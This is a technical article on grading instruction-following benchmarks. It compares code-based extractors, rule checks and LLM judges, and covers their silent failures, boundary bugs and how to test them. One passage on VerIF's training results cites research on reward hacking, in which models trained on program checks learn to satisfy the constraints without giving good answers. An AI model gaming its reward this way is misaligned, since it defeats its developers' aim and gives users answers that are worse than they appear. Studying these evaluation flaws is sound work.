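Long lists might explain much of that gap. A weaker extractor might explain some of it, since the preprint doesn't specify which model did the retyping for the 78.7% figure. Alternatively, the second reading may be correct, which would mean the retyping method was right on about 94% of questions, close to ComplexBench's result. But the new pipeline would then have to be right on 99.6% of all questions, which would be surprisingly high given that a 32-billion-parameter judge decides some of them without any help from rules.

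A breakdown by requirement would settle most of this. The most informative comparison would run both extractors on the same replies, with the same rule checks and judge, and count only the questions that have rule labels. This would isolate the effect of the code.

### Easier questions for the judge

The 98.4% is not comparable with the 88% that Wen and colleagues measured on ComplexBench, because the questions are different. Wang and colleagues removed all subjective requirements from their dataset to make the results more reliable. The remaining questions are mostly about topic, such as whether a set of comments is about takeaway coupons, and few concern whether a text is sound or appealing.

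Topic requirements make up about 28% of Meeseeks's tags. If the figures refer to single questions, and topic requirements make up a similar share of those questions, the judge must be right on at least 94% of the topic questions, even if it made all of the pipeline's remaining errors. GPT-4 was right on only 86% of ComplexBench's open-ended questions. At that rate, the judge's mistakes on topic alone would have lowered Meeseeks's accuracy by nearly four points, more than twice its total error.

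Removing subjective requirements is reasonable for a benchmark, since people disagree about them too. But the accuracy figure is then weak evidence of how well a pipeline would grade tone or helpfulness. Better extraction can't help with those qualities if the judge reads the whole reply to grade them.

### Later versions

The 98.4% comes from the May 2025 preprint, when the dataset was entirely in Chinese and had 38 capability tags. *Meeseeks* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the version published in the proceedings of a July 2026 conference, covers Chinese and English, has 32 tags and gives models up to 20 rounds of feedback. Its abstract still puts the dataset at over 700 prompts but reports no grading accuracy. The public repository's guide, Meituan's *Meeseeks Benchmark*, gives instructions for 11 languages, including Arabic, Russian and Japanese.

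A check on Chinese replies is weak evidence that the functions work in the other languages. Chinese length limits usually count characters, while English ones usually count words, so the same leftover greeting can change the two counts by very different amounts. Models may also introduce and number their lists differently in each language, and the functions depend on these details.

### When extraction fails without an error

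According to the preprint, the general extractor takes over when the coding extractor "fails", but neither the preprint nor Meituan's guide to the repository defines failure. Crashes are the easiest failures to detect, for example when the model writes invalid Python or the function stops with an error message. If only crashes trigger the fallback, it will miss patterns that match nothing, which are an ordinary mistake. Python doesn't treat them as errors. `re.sub` returns the whole reply unchanged, and `re.findall` returns an empty list.

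A pattern can fail to match because of a single character. Chinese text often uses wide punctuation marks that look almost the same as the narrow ones on an English keyboard, but a pattern with a narrow colon won't match a wide one. The preprint's spam report has a similar mismatch as printed, with a long dash before the closing note in the reply but three hyphens in the pattern. Typesetting software probably turned the reply's hyphens into a dash, in which case the function works. If a reply really did contain a long dash, the function would remove the opening remark but leave the closing note, and the output would look plausible despite about a dozen extra words at the end.

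The opposite error is to cut too much. In regular expressions, `.*` is "greedy", so it matches as much text as it can. The first half of the sample pattern therefore deletes everything up to the *last* place where "# Research Report: " occurs. If the report's final section had the heading "## Research Report: Recommendations", which contains the same text, the function would delete the whole report except for that section. Writing `.*?` instead would make the pattern stop at the first occurrence.

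To see how such errors affect verdicts, take a flawless reply to the prompt for 80 comments, with one line of greeting before the comments and one line of farewell after them. Assume that the rule checks do what their labels suggest, and that neither extra line happens to be 10 characters long:

| What the extractor returns | 80 comments? | 10 characters each? | No repeats? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 80 comments | Pass | Pass | Pass |
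| The whole reply as one item | False fail | False fail | Pass |
| All 82 lines | False fail | False fail | Pass |
| Only the last 40 comments | False fail | Pass | Pass |
| An empty list | False fail | Pass | Pass |

In the last row, the reply passes two checks even though the extractor found no comments. An empty list has no items of the wrong length and no repeats, so simple versions of both checks pass. A careful programmer would make both checks fail on an empty list or, better, treat it as an extraction error.

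Every faulty extraction in the table causes at least one false fail, so the reply no longer counts towards the utility rate. With an imperfect reply, the same faults can produce false passes. If the only comment of nine characters is among the 40 that the function lost, the length check passes. If the reply has only 78 comments, counting the greeting and the farewell as comments brings the total to 80. Leftover numbering can hide duplicates, because "12. Great deal" and "57. Great deal" are different strings.

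When the length of a single text is being checked, leftover remarks raise the count, so they cause false fails against a maximum and false passes against a minimum. Cutting too much has the opposite effect. Extraction errors also affect keyword requirements. For example, one prompt in Meituan's guide forbids the words "this", "good" and "that". If the extractor left in a greeting such as "Here are the comments that you asked for", the response would fail even if every comment obeyed the rule.

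The 98.4% figure also covers extraction, so silent failures account for at most 1.6% of results if the annotators' sample was representative. That limit applies to the replies they checked, and a newer model that introduces its answers differently or uses unusual numbering could cause more failures without any change to the pipeline.

Swapping the extraction and judging models when setting up Meeseeks would also produce no error message. Meituan recommends the programming model for extraction and the general-purpose one for judging, as in the preprint. In the configuration file, however, the extractor's settings begin with "QWEN" and the judge's begin with "QWEN_CODER". A user who matches models to settings by name will swap the two, and the pipeline would presumably still run.

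### Testing the extracted text

The simplest safeguard is to check that the extracted text isn't empty and is shorter than the reply. An empty result almost always means that either the extraction failed or the evaluated model didn't write the requested text. A second extractor or a person can determine which happened.

An unchanged reply is more ambiguous, because many replies contain only the requested text and should be returned whole. This is especially common after the first round in Meeseeks, where the feedback message in Meituan's guide tells the evaluated model to output only the answer. Sending every unchanged reply to the fallback would lose much of the saving from using code. A better approach would be to have the extractor state whether there is anything to remove before it writes the function. If its output mentions a greeting but the function removes nothing, the pipeline can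 detect the contradiction and try again.

A length test also misses partial failures. In the long-dash case, the function removes the opening remark but leaves the closing note, so its output is still shorter than the reply. Counting the substitutions would catch this. Python's `re.subn`, a variant of the same command, returns the number of replacements along with the text. The sample pattern should make two, one at each end, so a count of one would reveal the problem.

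The code can also use commands that crash when they find nothing. Python's `index` command searches for an exact phrase and raises an error if the phrase is missing. With `index` in place of `re.sub`, a fallback that responds only to crashes would also catch missing markers. The similar command `find` is riskier because it returns −1 when it finds nothing, and Python treats −1 as the position of the last character. A function that extracts the text from that position onward would return a single character without raising an error.

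None of these tests would detect a greedy pattern that finds its markers and deletes most of a report. For single texts, the pipeline could show a model the first and last sentences of the extracted text and everything the function removed, then ask whether the cuts are in the right places. The removed text is usually short, so it adds little to the prompt, and an unusually long removal is itself a sign of a possible error. For numbered lists, a program can compare the number of extracted items with the highest number in the reply. If the numbering ends at 80 but the list has 79 items, the function may have missed an item or the evaluated model may have skipped a number, so the mismatch should trigger a closer look rather than a fail.

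A program can also check that every extracted item occurs word for word in the reply. This catches items the extractor invented or altered, whether it retyped them directly or wrote them into a function, but it doesn't catch items the extractor left out.

The pipeline also has to run code that one model has just written after reading another model's text. The usual precautions are to run the code in an isolated environment, without access to files or the network, and with a time limit. The time limit also helps with accuracy, because some regular expressions take extremely long on certain texts, and the limit turns the delay into an error that the fallback can handle.

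The fallback needs monitoring because it returns to retyping, the method that Wang and colleagues set out to replace. It probably receives the harder cases, such as long lists with irregular layouts, on which retyping is least reliable. A pipeline that triggers the fallback more readily will therefore have fewer silent code failures but more dropped and invented items. Whether that improves accuracy depends on how often each method fails on those replies. A developer can measure this by running both methods on a sample of them and comparing the extracted texts by hand.

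Meituan's feedback messages make some of this checking easier. When a comment has the wrong length, the message includes the extracted comment and its measured count. If the extracted text is actually a greeting, the extractor is at fault. The guide's example shows no such message for requirements that pass, so developers need to save the extracted text for every question and read some of it to find false passes.

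## The rule checks and the mistakes they make

A rule check always gives the same verdict on the same text, so rerunning it won't reveal a mistake in the rule. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a benchmark that many later sets of rule checks build on. It has 541 prompts, each with one to three instructions that a short program can check. The instructions are of 25 kinds, such as a minimum number of words, a forbidden keyword, no commas, or an answer entirely in JSON (a standard format for structured data). IFEval has no extractor, so each program checks the whole reply.

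Under *strict* scoring, the program checks the reply exactly as the model wrote it, which produces some false fails. For example, if an email has to end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that sentence in bold, the reply fails because the Markdown asterisks break the match.

*Loose* scoring runs the same program on eight versions of the reply and passes the reply if any of them passes. The versions are the unedited reply and every combination of three edits: removing the asterisks, deleting the first line, and deleting the last line. Deleting the first and last lines is a crude form of extraction, meant to remove remarks like "Sure, here it is:" and "Hope it helps."

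But the first line that loose scoring deletes may be part of the answer. If the limit is 100 words and a reply has 110, including 15 in its opening paragraph, loose scoring deletes that paragraph, counts 95 words and passes the reply. Deleting the last line can likewise hide a forbidden comma. Loose scoring can also check each instruction against a different version of the reply. If a user asks for a title and at most 100 words in total, a reply with an 8-word title and 96 words of text passes the title check with its title included and the length check with it removed.

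Loose scoring can only turn fails into passes, so it can't correct a false pass. For example, if a 1,998-word report meets a 2,000-word minimum only because the words in a greeting are counted, it still passes under loose scoring.

GPT-4 followed every instruction in 76.9% of prompts under strict scoring and 79.3% under loose scoring. For a small version of Google's PaLM 2, the figures were 43.1% and 47.0%. Loose scoring corrects some false fails but also creates false passes, and the scores alone don't show how much each contributes to the gains. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend loose scoring only as a complement to strict scoring. Developers still report both. *Jais 2* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, includes both scores and gives zero to any reply that is incoherent or in the wrong language, since such a reply could otherwise earn credit for having the right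 number of words.

### When the rule and the instruction disagree

*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports several faults in IFEval. One prompt asks for the character "#" at least four times, but the program that counts characters accepts only the letters a to z. Another asks for the letter "o" at least six times, but its check is set to require fewer than six, so it gives every reply the wrong result. A third prompt tells the model to repeat a sentence that contains commas and also to avoid commas.

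Dong and colleagues corrected these prompts and describe them as few. They measured GPT-5 at 95.9%, which means it failed about 22 prompts. When scores are that high, even a few faulty prompts could easily change the order of the leading models.

The sample rule that Wen and colleagues print in ComplexBench uses `len(...) < 200` where the instruction calls for `<=`, so it wrongly fails a text of exactly 200 characters.

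Few texts are exactly 200 characters long, so the error rarely matters here, but it would matter much more with small numbers. A program that checked "at most three bullet points" as "fewer than three" would fail every reply with three bullet points, and most models would probably write three. An exact length, such as the Meeseeks label [10,10], makes sense only if the program includes both ends of the range, because no number is both greater than 10 and less than 10.

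Some instructions don't give an exact limit. To check for "around 450 words", the programmer has to choose a tolerance, which the evaluated model isn't given.

Others don't specify which form of the text to check. *CAPITU* (Bonás, Malaquias Junior and colleagues, 2026) tests models in Brazilian Portuguese with 59 kinds of instruction, all checked by rules. One prompt asks for a reply that begins with the word "Observando". Claude Haiku 4.5 made it the first word of a heading, and the check failed the reply because its first character was "#", the Markdown symbol for a heading. In a chat window, a reader would see "Observando" first. The model did this on 13 prompts, and Bonás and colleagues count it as the model's error. Loose scoring would have passed the "Observando" reply, because the paragraph after the heading also begins with that word.

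A second example from CAPITU looks impossible as written. The reply must have exactly eight lines, and the first letters of those lines must spell "CÉU" (sky), which has only three letters. Bonás and colleagues attribute the failure to another "#" heading. They also describe the check as using the first letter of each *sentence*, while the prompt specifies each *line*, so three sentences spread over eight lines might pass the check without doing what the prompt asks.

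### Words, characters and sentences

The English example in Meeseeks's public guide asks for comments of exactly 7 characters. One comment, "mom prouds of you", has 17 characters, or 14 without the spaces, but Meituan's checker gives its "character count" as 4. The comment has four words, so the checker is evidently counting words instead of characters. The mistake probably comes from translating a Chinese prompt, since length limits in Chinese are set in characters.

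This verdict is right because the comment fails on either reading, but the program would give wrong verdicts on other comments. It would fail "Love it", which has exactly 7 characters counting the space, because it counts two words, and it would pass a seven-word comment with 40 characters. The feedback also misleads the evaluated model, which is supposed to use it to correct the reply.

The printed ComplexBench sample has a similar problem. Its English translation changes the limit from 200 characters to 200 words, but `len` still counts characters. The translated example has about 90 words and more than 600 characters, so the rule would fail it even though it is less than half the permitted length.

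Even in English, programmers have to define what counts as a word or a sentence. CAPITU's word counter removes punctuation, then splits the text at spaces. Such a program counts "up-to-date" as one word if it deletes the hyphens and as three if it replaces them with spaces. A program that ends a sentence at every full stop counts four sentences in "Dr. Smith arrived at 3.15 p.m."

Across languages the differences are larger:

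- **Words.** Chinese has no spaces between words, so a program that splits at spaces may count a whole paragraph as one word. *MaXIFE* (2025), a benchmark in 23 languages, uses one method for languages such as English and French, another for Chinese, Japanese and Korean, where it counts characters, and a third for languages such as Hindi and Tamil.
- **Characters.** A computer can store the "é" in "café" as one code or as an "e" followed by a separate accent, so the word can have four characters or five. *The African Language Tax* (2026), a study of what it costs to process African languages, avoids this by converting all text to one standard form before counting. That doesn't settle every case. The Hindi word हिन्दी consists of six codes, but a reader might see two or three characters.
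- **Sentences.** Chinese sentences end with "。" instead of a full stop. *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?* (2026) uses separate end marks for each language. It measures sentence length in characters for Chinese and in words for five other languages, and therefore draws no conclusions from the combined lengths.
- **Keywords.** Malay forms many plurals by repetition, as in "buku-buku" (books), so a program that counts the keyword "buku" has to treat this as either one occurrence or two. MaXIFE has four methods for matching keywords.

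Some requirements exist only in certain languages. *M-IFEval* (2025) extends IFEval to Spanish, French and Japanese, and includes Spanish prompts about how often the letter "ñ" appears. IFEval's original letter counter would have rejected "ñ" for the same reason it rejected "#".

### Checks written by a model

Writing a program to check every requirement takes time, so some developers have a language model write the programs. In *CCTU*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this for a benchmark of 200 tasks in which models have to use tools, such as search functions, under restrictions such as those on the number of calls and the format of the answer. Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose model, wrote the checks. Computer science graduate students then reviewed and corrected the code for each task until two students in a row found nothing wrong. They changed the code for 54 of the 200 tasks, and 35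 of those needed a second round of changes.

One of the faulty checks was too strict. The requirement was to format the entire reply in Markdown, using elements "such as headings, lists, bold/italic text, links, and code blocks". Qwen's program passed a reply only if it had a heading, a list and emphasised text. The corrected program accepts any one of the three. This removes most of the false fails, but a reply whose only Markdown is a link or a code block still fails. A long plain reply with one bold word now passes, although the requirement applies to the entire reply.

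Another program, meant to check that a reply was valid JSON, also failed replies with fewer than 10 or more than 30 words. The task had a separate check for length, so a 35-word reply in valid JSON would have counted as two violations instead of one. CCTU's strictest score would hardly change, because a reply with any violation gets no credit. But Ye and colleagues also report how often models violate each kind of requirement, and the extra failures would have made models look worse at formatting than they are.

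### Turning an instruction into a formula

CCTU's developers could review the checks because they knew the tasks in advance. Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, describe a system called NSVIF that writes new checks for whatever instruction it receives, without human review. It treats the instruction as a logical formula:

verify(I, O) = SAT if O ⊨ f(C), otherwise UNSAT

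Here, I is the instruction, O is the output, and C is the set of requirements in the instruction. The formula f(C) combines the requirements with "and", "or", "not" and "if". The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies", and SAT and UNSAT stand for satisfied and unsatisfied.

Take an invented instruction, "Write about sport in under 100 words, or write about music and mention jazz." A language model first lists the four requirements and writes the formula:

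(sport ∧ under 100 words) ∨ (music ∧ jazz)

Next, the model writes Python programs to check the word limit and the keyword, and short prompts for a judge to check the two topics. If a program crashes, the model gets three attempts by default to repair it. If those fail, a judge checks that requirement too. Finally, Z3, a program that solves logical formulas, combines the results. For a 120-word text about music that mentions jazz, the first half of the formula is false and the second half is true, so the output passes. A grader that required all four answers to be yes would fail it.

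By this stage Z3 has little left to solve, because every requirement already has a yes-or-no answer. Writing the correct formula is harder, and it depends on the language model.

Su and colleagues tested NSVIF on VIFBench, a set of 820 pairs of instructions and outputs that they built for the purpose. In 391 pairs the output satisfies the instruction, and in 429 it doesn't. The instructions are English writing tasks with 2 to 10 requirements each. The table shows the results with GPT-4.1 as the language model throughout:

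| Method | False passes | False fails | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge, whole instruction | 347 | 2 | 57% |
| One judge with an optimised prompt | 41 | 173 | 74% |
| Judges in three roles that debate | 117 | 60 | 78% |
| Formula, judge decides each requirement | 81 | 49 | 84% |
| NSVIF (formula, code and judge) | 23 | 18 | 95% |

The plain judge missed 347 of the 429 bad outputs. Its F1 of 69% makes it look better than it is, because a program that passed every output would have an F1 of 65% on the same data. Comparing the last two rows is the fairest way to measure what code adds, because both methods split the instruction and use a formula. Adding code cut the errors from 130 to 41.

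All 23 of NSVIF's false passes occurred because GPT-4.1, when running a program, retyped the text being checked with changes instead of copying it, and the changed text satisfied the instruction. Extractors that retype text have the same weakness. Passing the original text directly to the program should prevent these errors. Of the 18 false fails, 12 came from judging tone or topic, and four occurred when a program couldn't be repaired and the judge then got the answer wrong.

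VIFBench favours code in three ways. Su and colleagues labelled the countable requirements with Python programs, so NSVIF's programs and the judges were both scored on how well they matched other programs. The prompts also include definitions that users usually omit, for example that a title is a line starting with a single "#". Finally, Su and colleagues produced bad outputs by leaving one countable requirement out of the prompt, so outputs are rarely wrong because of their tone or topic, and a grader that ignored both could probably do very well. The 95% is therefore good evidence that a strong model can write a correct word counter when the definition is clear, but weaker evidence about ordinary instructions.

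The method also needs a capable model. GPT-4o-mini put at least one requirement in the wrong category in 508 of the 820 instructions. It wrote programs to check topics, for instance by searching a text for the word "education". With this model, NSVIF passed only about a quarter of the good outputs.

NSVIF also used 160 times as many input tokens as the plain judge, about 159,000 per item with GPT-4.1. Much of that would be unnecessary on a benchmark that repeats the same kinds of requirement, because developers could write each check once and review it by hand.

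### Testing a rule set

Rule checks are programs, and developers can test them like other programs, on inputs for which they know the correct result. For the requirement "at most 200 words", a small set of tests could look like this:

| Test text | Correct result | Mistake it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 150 words | Pass | The check fails everything |
| 250 words | Fail | The check passes everything |
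| 199, 200 and 201 words | Pass, pass, fail | `<` instead of `<=` |
| 200 words in a list with "-" before each item | Pass | Counting list markers as words |
| 40 words, over 200 characters | Pass | Counting characters |
| Empty text | Extraction error | Treating missing text as a short answer |

A set of outputs for testing a rule check needs both outputs that should pass and outputs that should fail. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) generates large numbers of faulty outputs to see which ones a check accepts. A buggy check for JSON commands accepted 87% of them because it looked for the required fields but ignored wrong values and extra fields. A stricter version accepted none. But all 500 JSON outputs were faulty, so a check that rejected everything would have done equally well.

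Developers can find many false fails by running a correct solution through the check. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), which builds a benchmark for coding models, reports 28 defects in its checks, including 24 false fails and two false passes. The benchmark's developers had first blamed the evaluated model in all but one case. They also solved each task by the method its specification prescribed, to see whether the required precision was attainable. For text, developers can write a reply by hand that follows the whole instruction, which would quickly reveal the problem with "CÉU" and eight lines.

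A model can help with the search. Dong and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini each prompt together with the code of its check and asked whether the two were consistent. It flagged 898 of 900 test cases with deliberate errors, although they had refined its instructions on those same cases. *AutoPyVerifier* (2026) has a model rewrite a check based on examples of its false passes and false fails. Some of the test cases should still come from people. According to *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025), tests that models write for code often miss boundary conditions and the kinds of mistake that human programmers make.

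Invented cases reveal only the mistakes that someone has thought of, so developers also need to check verdicts on real replies. Bonás and colleagues had a person grade 100 CAPITU cases without seeing the checks' verdicts. The person agreed with all 53 passes but disagreed with 8 of the 47 fails. Five of those eight replies were bullet lists that failed because the check required a minimum number of items that the prompt never mentioned. Two contained "nos", which can mean "us" but here meant "in the", and the check counted it as a forbidden first-person pronoun. The last used a connective that was missing from the check's word list.

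Bonás and colleagues conclude that CAPITU's scores are lower bounds on what the models can do. That is likely but not certain, since a false-pass rate of about 5% could still produce 53 passes with no errors. The uncertainty is greater for a single check. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) compared 19 checks with human labels, using 15 to 31 replies for each. After one bug was fixed, 18 of the checks matched the labels perfectly. For a check with 15 matches out of 15, the true error rate could still be as high as 18%.

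## Code alone, judge alone, and the two combined

In *VERIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested programs and judges separately and then together, and used the combination to train models. They call a requirement *hard* if simple rules can check it and *soft* if checking it requires understanding the text, regardless of its difficulty.

The test data come from IFBench, where each item has an instruction and two responses, and the grader must pick the response that follows the instruction better. The hard requirements concern length, format and keywords, and the soft ones concern style and content. The worse response violates only hard requirements in the "hard pairs" below, and only soft ones in the "soft pairs". The last column seems to include pairs that violate both. A language model wrote the programs. The judges are QwQ-32B, which reasons at length before it answers, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct,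 which is more than twice as large but answers without long reasoning.

| Grader | Hard pairs | Soft pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs alone | 60.6% | 13.2% | 48.6% |
| QwQ-32B alone | 31.5% | 48.1% | 37.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B alone | 19.7% | 45.3% | 28.6% |
| Programs and QwQ-32B | 61.3% | 48.1% | 58.1% |

Most of these figures are below 50%, the rate expected from tossing a coin. Peng and colleagues don't explain this, but ties are the likely reason. If both responses are within the word limit, a word counter passes both and can't choose between them, and a tie presumably counts as an error. That would explain why programs alone get only 13.2% on soft pairs. The figures are therefore useful for comparing the graders in the table, but they aren't comparable to the 88% agreement on single questions that Wen and colleagues measured on ComplexBench.

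The combination does about as well on each kind of pair as the better of its two parts. Adding the judge to the programs gains 0.7 points on hard pairs, and adding the programs to the judge gains nothing on soft pairs. The judges were weakest on keywords and length, which are also the easiest to check with a program.

Reasoning improved the judge by 12 points on hard pairs but only 3 on soft ones. Since programs can check the hard requirements instead, this suggests that the choice of judge hardly matters in a combined system, although training gave a different result.

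### Training on the combined verdicts

VerIF turns the verdicts on a response into a reward by averaging two numbers:

reward = (h + s) / 2

Here h is 1 if the response meets every hard requirement and 0 otherwise, and s is defined the same way for the soft requirements. Suppose a user asks for a formal letter to a landlord that is under 200 words and mentions the lease. A formal letter of 150 words that never mentions the lease has h = 0 and s = 1, so its reward is 0.5. A formal letter of 300 words that also leaves out the lease gets 0.5 too, because failing a second requirement of the same kind does not lower the reward further.

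The training set has 22,000 instructions with an average of 6.2 requirements each. To keep unrealistic instructions rare, Peng and colleagues started from existing responses and had a model describe requirements that each response already met. Scripts set the length limits from the responses' actual lengths. Qwen2.5-72B wrote the programs for the hard requirements, and the researchers found almost no errors when they read through the programs.

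However, the prompt they give for writing such programs contains one. Its worked example for "The word 'huge' should appear 3 times" counts "huge" even inside longer words, so a response with "huge" twice and "hugely" once would pass.

During training, the model writes 16 responses to each instruction, and an algorithm makes responses like the higher-scoring ones more likely. The table shows results for Tulu 3 SFT, an open model that had previously learned only from example answers. The IFEval figures show the share of prompts for which the model followed every instruction, under strict scoring. Multi-IF extends IFEval to three-turn conversations in several languages, and CFBench covers a wide range of requirements.

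| Verdicts used in training | IFEval | Multi-IF, third turn | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 68.4 | 40.3 | 63.0 |
| Programs for hard, QwQ for soft | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72.0 |
| QwQ for both | 81.7 | 51.2 | 70.0 |
| QwQ for soft, hard ignored | 76.2 | 52.0 | 73.0 |
| Programs for hard, soft ignored | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59.0 |
| Programs for hard, Qwen2.5-72B for soft | 76.9 | 48.5 | 71.0 |

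Training with program checks alone left the model worse on CFBench than before training. About 78% of the requirements in the training set were soft, and the program checks gave no credit for meeting them. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) addresses a related problem, that program checks reward a response for satisfying constraints whether or not it is a good answer.

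Using the judge for everything lowered scores much less. The 2.8-point difference on IFEval is 15 of its 541 prompts, and it could be chance, since there is only one result per method. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) also reports large gains on IFEval from training with a judge and checklists alone. Evidently, a judge that often fails to distinguish between two responses can still improve a model over thousands of them.

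The non-reasoning judge did worse than the pair test suggested, with a score 7.6 points lower on IFEval. To save time, VerIF has the judge give one verdict on all the soft requirements together, which Peng and colleagues suggest takes step-by-step reasoning. Another possible reason is that the judge also handled some of the format requirements. The paper lists format as hard in its method description but as soft in the dataset's statistics, because programs can't easily check some kinds of formatting, such as hierarchical structure. IFEval has many format instructions, so a weaker judge could lower the score even when programs check length and keywords.

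The improvement from 68.4 to 84.5 is probably slightly inflated, because Peng and colleagues also used IFEval to choose which saved version of the model to keep. The gains on Multi-IF and CFBench don't have this problem. The trained model also beat the full Tulu 3, which had learned from about 271,000 preference pairs and program-checked rewards and scored 79.7 on IFEval. It tied with Tulu 3 on CFBench and was slightly behind on FollowBench, another test of instruction-following. A second model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, rose from 59.9 to 75.6 on IFEval but only from 66 to 68 on CFBench. Neither model lost much on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, and some of those scores rose.

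The main practical drawback was the judge, QwQ, which took up eight GPUs. Waiting for its verdicts took about 80% of each training step. Peng and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter judge on about 130,000 of QwQ's verdicts. This judge ran on a single GPU, and the model trained with it scored 80.0 on IFEval, compared with 77.1 when the same small judge had not been trained on those verdicts.

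*STAIF* (2026) avoids merging the two kinds of verdict into one reward, and trains on soft and hard requirements in separate stages.

### Who assigns each requirement

In VerIF's training set, separate processes write the length limits and the style requirements, so most requirements are sorted between code and judge as the data are made. Requirements in existing instructions have to be sorted separately. One solution is to assign whole categories in advance. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes RUM, a grader for software-testing documents that uses rules for syntax and naming conventions and a language model for readability and coverage. ComplexBench instead stores a rule with each countable question.

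Qi, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTIF*, had a harder sorting problem. Their 707 instructions come from 50 real AI agents, and average 1,723 words and 11.9 requirements. GPT-4o assigned each requirement to one of three routes and wrote the check, and people reviewed every assignment:

- **Code.** A program checks the response directly, for instance for a keyword.
- **Judge.** GPT-4o answers a yes-or-no question about the response.
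- **Hybrid.** GPT-4o first copies out the relevant part, and a program then checks it. For "The abstract should be no less than 100 words", it copies out the abstract and the program counts the words.

Like ComplexBench's extractor, the hybrid route retypes the text it extracts, so it can make copying errors. The code route avoids these errors by skipping extraction, but it counts a greeting towards the length of the response.

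Before any of these checks, AGENTIF determines whether a conditional requirement applies. GPT-4o splits "if the output exceeds 100 words, include the keyword *paper*" into a question (does the output exceed 100 words?) and a requirement (include the keyword). If the answer is no, the requirement is not scored. In conditional tasks, ComplexBench instead fails the dependent questions when the evaluated model chooses the wrong branch.

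A mistake in this first step changes the number of requirements that count. Suppose ten requirements apply to a response and it meets six, for a score of 60%. If the condition check wrongly excludes one of the four unmet requirements, the score rises to 6/9, or 67%. If it wrongly adds a requirement that the response doesn't meet, the score falls to 6/11, or 55%. The top three models on AGENTIF are within 1.4 points of each other, so even rare mistakes like these could change their order.

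Even when condition checks are correct, they can also make scores harder to compare. Some rules apply only if the evaluated model does something specific, such as a rule about Markdown that applies only if the response uses Markdown. A model that writes plain text then has fewer requirements to meet than one that uses headings and tables.

In the 100-word example, a program could count the words, but AGENTIF's prompt turns every condition into a yes-or-no question for a language model. Unless the reviewers replaced that question with a program, a judge has to estimate the word count before a program can look for the keyword.

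Models find conditions difficult. Qi and colleagues took conditional requirements that four evaluated models had failed, removed the conditions, and tested the models again. More than 30% of the failures disappeared, which suggests that the models had misjudged whether the condition applied. GPT-4o, one of the four, is also AGENTIF's judge, but Qi and colleagues don't report how accurately it checks conditions.

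### Labels and fixed detectors in ComplexIF

A more recent design is ComplexIF, which Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) introduced in *COMPLEXIF*. It tests models on conversations of up to ten user turns and grades only the final response. One part of the benchmark has format constraints that programs check. The other has 1,471 tasks with 10,003 *rubric items*, which are yes-or-no questions like ComplexBench's, and these go through several steps:

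1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labels each item in an existing set of human-written rubrics as program-checkable or not.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 writes new tasks modelled on the old ones, with new items that are meant to keep the old items' labels.
3. Software compares each checkable item with a fixed set of *detectors*, which are programs for common requirements such as word counts, format markers and required phrases.
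4. If a detector matches, it decides the item. All other items of the task go to the judge in a single call, including checkable ones that no detector matched.

Detectors decide 2,044 items, or about 20%. The judge decides the other 7,959, an average of more than five per call.

No model writes a new program in this process, so a handful of well-tested detectors can check thousands of items. But the process can still match an item to the wrong detector, for instance by pairing an item that concerns the length of one paragraph with a detector that measures the length of the whole response. Xu and colleagues don't report how accurate the labels or the matches are.

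To test how much the verdicts depend on the judge, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS 120B each graded the same responses. The average share of tasks with every item passed was 68.1% under Claude, 64.3% under GPT-OSS and 61.2% under GPT-5.5. The detectors' verdicts were the same all three times, so the whole difference comes from the items that went to a judge. Pairs of judges agreed on 93–95% of those items, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.53–0.64 because about 90% of items pass under any judge. The ranking of the 14 evaluated models hardly changed from judge to judge.

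Xu and colleagues removed 462 items that neither code nor a judge could grade. These items asked about earlier turns or the whole conversation, so a grader of the final response couldn't decide them.

### What a wrong label costs

The effect of a wrong label depends on its direction. If a countable requirement goes to the judge, the verdict is only as accurate as the judge's counting. Sending 100 of ComplexBench's countable questions to GPT-4 instead of the rules would have added about 13 errors. Newer judges count better, so they would probably add fewer errors, but the verdicts would still vary from judge to judge.

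Using a program to check a soft requirement can do far more damage. With GPT-4o-mini, NSVIF rejected most of the good outputs, partly because it checked topics by searching for particular words. Such a program also favours evaluated models that happen to use those words, which can change the models' ranking.

It is therefore safer to send doubtful cases to the judge, as ComplexIF does when no detector matches. In one of its examples, a detector checks whether a response contains an emoji, and the judge decides whether the response suggests a hashtag. A program that searched for "#" would also accept a Markdown heading.

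Ignoring a requirement can be worse than assigning it to the weaker grader. In VerIF's training experiment, IFEval scores were 84.5 when programs checked the hard requirements, 81.7 when the judge checked them, and 76.2 when they went unchecked. A sorting step that discards requirements as unclear or inapplicable therefore needs as much testing as the checks.

Some requirements have no correct label because they combine two conditions. For example, the Meeseeks question "Are there 80 colloquial comments?" covers both count and style. Splitting it into two questions solves the problem, but adding a label like AGENTIF's "hybrid" does not, because a program still does the final check.

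Developers can look for wrong labels by also sending a sample of the program-checked requirements to a judge and reading the cases where the verdicts differ. Each difference points to a miscount, a faulty program or a wrong label.

### Judges that run code while judging

A judge with access to a code interpreter can read the response, decide that a requirement needs counting, and write a program to do it, so it doesn't need labels in advance. If the response is itself software, the judge can also run it.

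Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, paired a correct solution with a faulty one by GPT-4 for each of 310 competition-level programming problems. The judge had to pick the correct solution. A code-execution tool raised its agreement with the correct answers from below 42% to about 72%, according to He and colleagues' survey of judges for software engineering.

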